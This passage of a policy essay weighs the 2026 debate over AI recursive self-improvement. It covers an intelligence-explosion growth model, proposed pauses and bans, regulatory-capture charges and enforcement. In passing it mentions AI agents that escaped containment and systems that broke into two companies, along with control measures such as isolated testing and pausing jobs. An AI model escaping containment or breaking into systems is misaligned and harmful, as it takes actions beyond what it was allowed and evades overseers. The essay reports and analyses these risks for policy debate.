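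Paul Christiano's warning that week was stronger evidence because he had long argued that takeoff would be gradual and that people could make AI safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." He was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce that risk. A few days later, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him.

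### Ten times as fast in 17 months

The September paper by Chan and colleagues gave governments the fullest version of the argument so far. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Clark, Pachocki and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Eth and Davidson, who in 2025 had made the case for a software intelligence explosion, also took part, so the paper is not an independent check on their work.

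Chan and colleagues first estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In tests, models used around 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models.

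They then calculate how fast progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort, and suppose

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

As in the chip example, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new term, λ (lambda), measures how much faster progress becomes when effort rises. With full automation, better software means proportionally more research effort, so E rises in step with A and φ = 1 + λ − β. Averaging earlier estimates for three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, hence φ = 1.39. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

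4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now, and a year's worth would take about five weeks.

The same equation gives infinite software quality less than two months later. Chan and colleagues point out that this is impossible, and that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few percent a year. The 17-month figure comes from very near the point where the equation breaks down. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks in the equation, but a large training run can take three months or more. Developers might avoid that delay by improving an AI model after its main training, but nobody knows how much improvement this would allow.

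The value of λ is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated work as one reason to expect a smaller gain. One likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the research staff, and the estimates include its effect in λ. Halving both λ and β leaves their ratio, the return to research, unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months. If λ falls while β stays the same, φ can drop below 1, in which case progress fizzles out.

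Chan and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say the evidence on computing power is mixed, that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, and that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. They conclude that an explosion is possible and that the stakes justify preparing for one. Their numbers support that conclusion much better than they support any particular date for an explosion.

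The paper first proposes gathering information on how companies use AI in their own research. Existing reporting laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify what to measure. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports on how much research AI does and how fast algorithms improve. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside companies, as nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants.

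Other proposals would let governments control the pace of AI development. Governments could limit how much capabilities increase in a given period, require developers to test automated researchers on isolated networks, and prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in a data center. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse these powers to slow every company except one it favors. They also want governments to write emergency plans in advance, along with safeguards against seizures of power.

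### Four remedies

By November, politicians, Anthropic's chief executive and his critics were all proposing to do something about self-improving AI, but they wanted very different things.

| | Amodei's November plan | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Casar's narrower ban | Statement against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Frontier laboratories | Superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits | AI that builds better AI | Anthropic |
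| Self-improving AI | Allowed, with a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Advanced development paused | Banned | Condemned |
| Other AI development | Continues, but government can block risky training | Advanced development paused | Outside the ban | No rule in the statement's main demand |
| Form | Outline for legislation | Bill in Congress | Priority for the next Congress | Public statement |

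Amodei set out the first in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides the measures in the table, he wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside laboratories. He opposed a general pause. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion because it would allow at most four to six large steps a year, however capable the automated researchers became.

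If a "much stronger" model means one doubling of software quality, the 60-to-90-day wait would start to slow progress after about eight to eleven months, when doublings in the calculation by Chan and colleagues begin to take less time than the wait. From then on, progress would be limited to between a 16-fold and a 64-fold improvement a year. That is still faster than the sixfold rate at which their calculation begins, but it isn't an explosion. The weak point is the phrase "much stronger," because a company could reach the same level through many small improvements, none of which required a wait.

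Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, which would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition had not defined superintelligence precisely enough to enforce. The bill's sponsors tried to solve this problem by naming precursor traits that officials could test for, but such a list can also cover systems that already exist. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize existing AI, though a supporter might answer that some existing systems had just broken into two companies.

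Casar's narrower ban concerns only recursive self-improvement, so its effect depends on how that term is defined. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some companies use it for any contribution by AI to better AI, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that developers had for years used each generation of models to help write code for the next. Under the broad definition, the ban would therefore outlaw ordinary programming tools at AI companies. If the term covered only fully autonomous processes, the ban might not yet affect anyone, because a company could keep a person nominally in charge. In September Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research under human supervision, and legislators would have to decide whether that was too much in order to write a useful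 law.

In the November 18 statement against Anthropic, the signatories called for people to curb the company's political influence and "reject its reckless bid for technological dominance." The statement has no legal mechanism. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists among the signatories the psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and the institute's leaders. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, added that Anthropic should stop pursuing self-improvement and press for a law that also binds its competitors.

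The institute's best evidence is Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. According to the institute, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced over 90% of its code, and that the company might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused the company of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that self-improvement was a competitive advantage. Both descriptions of the technology can be honest, but together they are a strong reason not to leave the decision to Anthropic. The institute goes too far in saying experts agree that self-improvement will produce uncontrollable systems, since Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors had just called that uncertain.

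### Capture, leaders and enforcement

David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' December article *AI leaders beg*. He had accused Anthropic of this before, and the company had rejected the charge. Amodei's plan would give officials great power over who may train advanced models, which could benefit a company with a large legal staff and friends in government. Scientific American had made a milder version of the point in June, writing that Anthropic wanted a way to slow a race in which it was a front-runner.

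There is evidence for and against Sacks's charge. In June, Anthropic had said that state laws should stand unless Congress matched its proposals. The institute reports that experts criticized a draft bill of Anthropic's, leaked in October, for weakening those laws. But the wait before using a much stronger model would delay the leader first, since it would be the first to have one. The government had also just shown, with the June export controls, that it could use its power against Anthropic. Sacks's charge is a reason to examine the thresholds, the cost of compliance and the choice of evaluators, but a rule can be good even if it helps the company that proposed it, and the charge doesn't answer whether automated research could get out of control.

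Others object that a pause would favor the leaders, as Socher did, or that rivals would ignore it and catch up. The first objection applies if everyone stops, since a company that was two months ahead would still be two months ahead after a six-month pause. The second applies if only law-abiding companies stop, which would cause the leader to lose its advantage. A critic can fairly raise either objection, but not both against the same pause.

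A pause that kept the leaders ahead would hurt their competitors, but that may be acceptable if the alternative is an intelligence explosion, in which a two-month lead could become an enormous difference in capability. A more serious problem is that competitors could catch up with a company that paused alone, and Anthropic used this to justify not doing so. Favaro and Clark admitted that companies can hide training runs far more easily than countries can hide missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead.

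Those who want a slowdown reply that verification is a technical problem people have barely worked on. Favaro and Clark pointed to the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but added that the machinery and trust behind such agreements took decades to build. Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. Another signatory of the July letter noted that companies might break antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown themselves, which is one reason to involve governments.

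Most laws rely on a count of the operations used to train a model, but a software explosion would depend on running finished models as researchers. From outside, a data center doing this may look much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were, and companies would resist showing them.

### Brussels, the polls and the law in December

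The European Commission may be the first authority to test its powers in the case of the escaped agents. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers think the AI Act exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the exemption would also cover much of the work that matters most to a fast takeoff, because a company would automate its research long before it had anything to sell.

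In an October AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure includes people who were only somewhat concerned, and people may dislike the pace of AI because of jobs or electricity bills. The polls suggest that voters would tolerate restrictions, but not that they had accepted the argument about an intelligence explosion or would give up much to prevent one.

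By early December, none of the four remedies had become law. Trump's June order bound federal agencies but left developers free to decline, although Lawfare argued that the order and the export controls together amounted to a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose how the testing framework worked. California's SB 53 already applied and New York's amended RAISE Act was due to take effect in January, but no American law limited how far or how fast a company could automate its own research. Since August 2, the European Commission had been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers.
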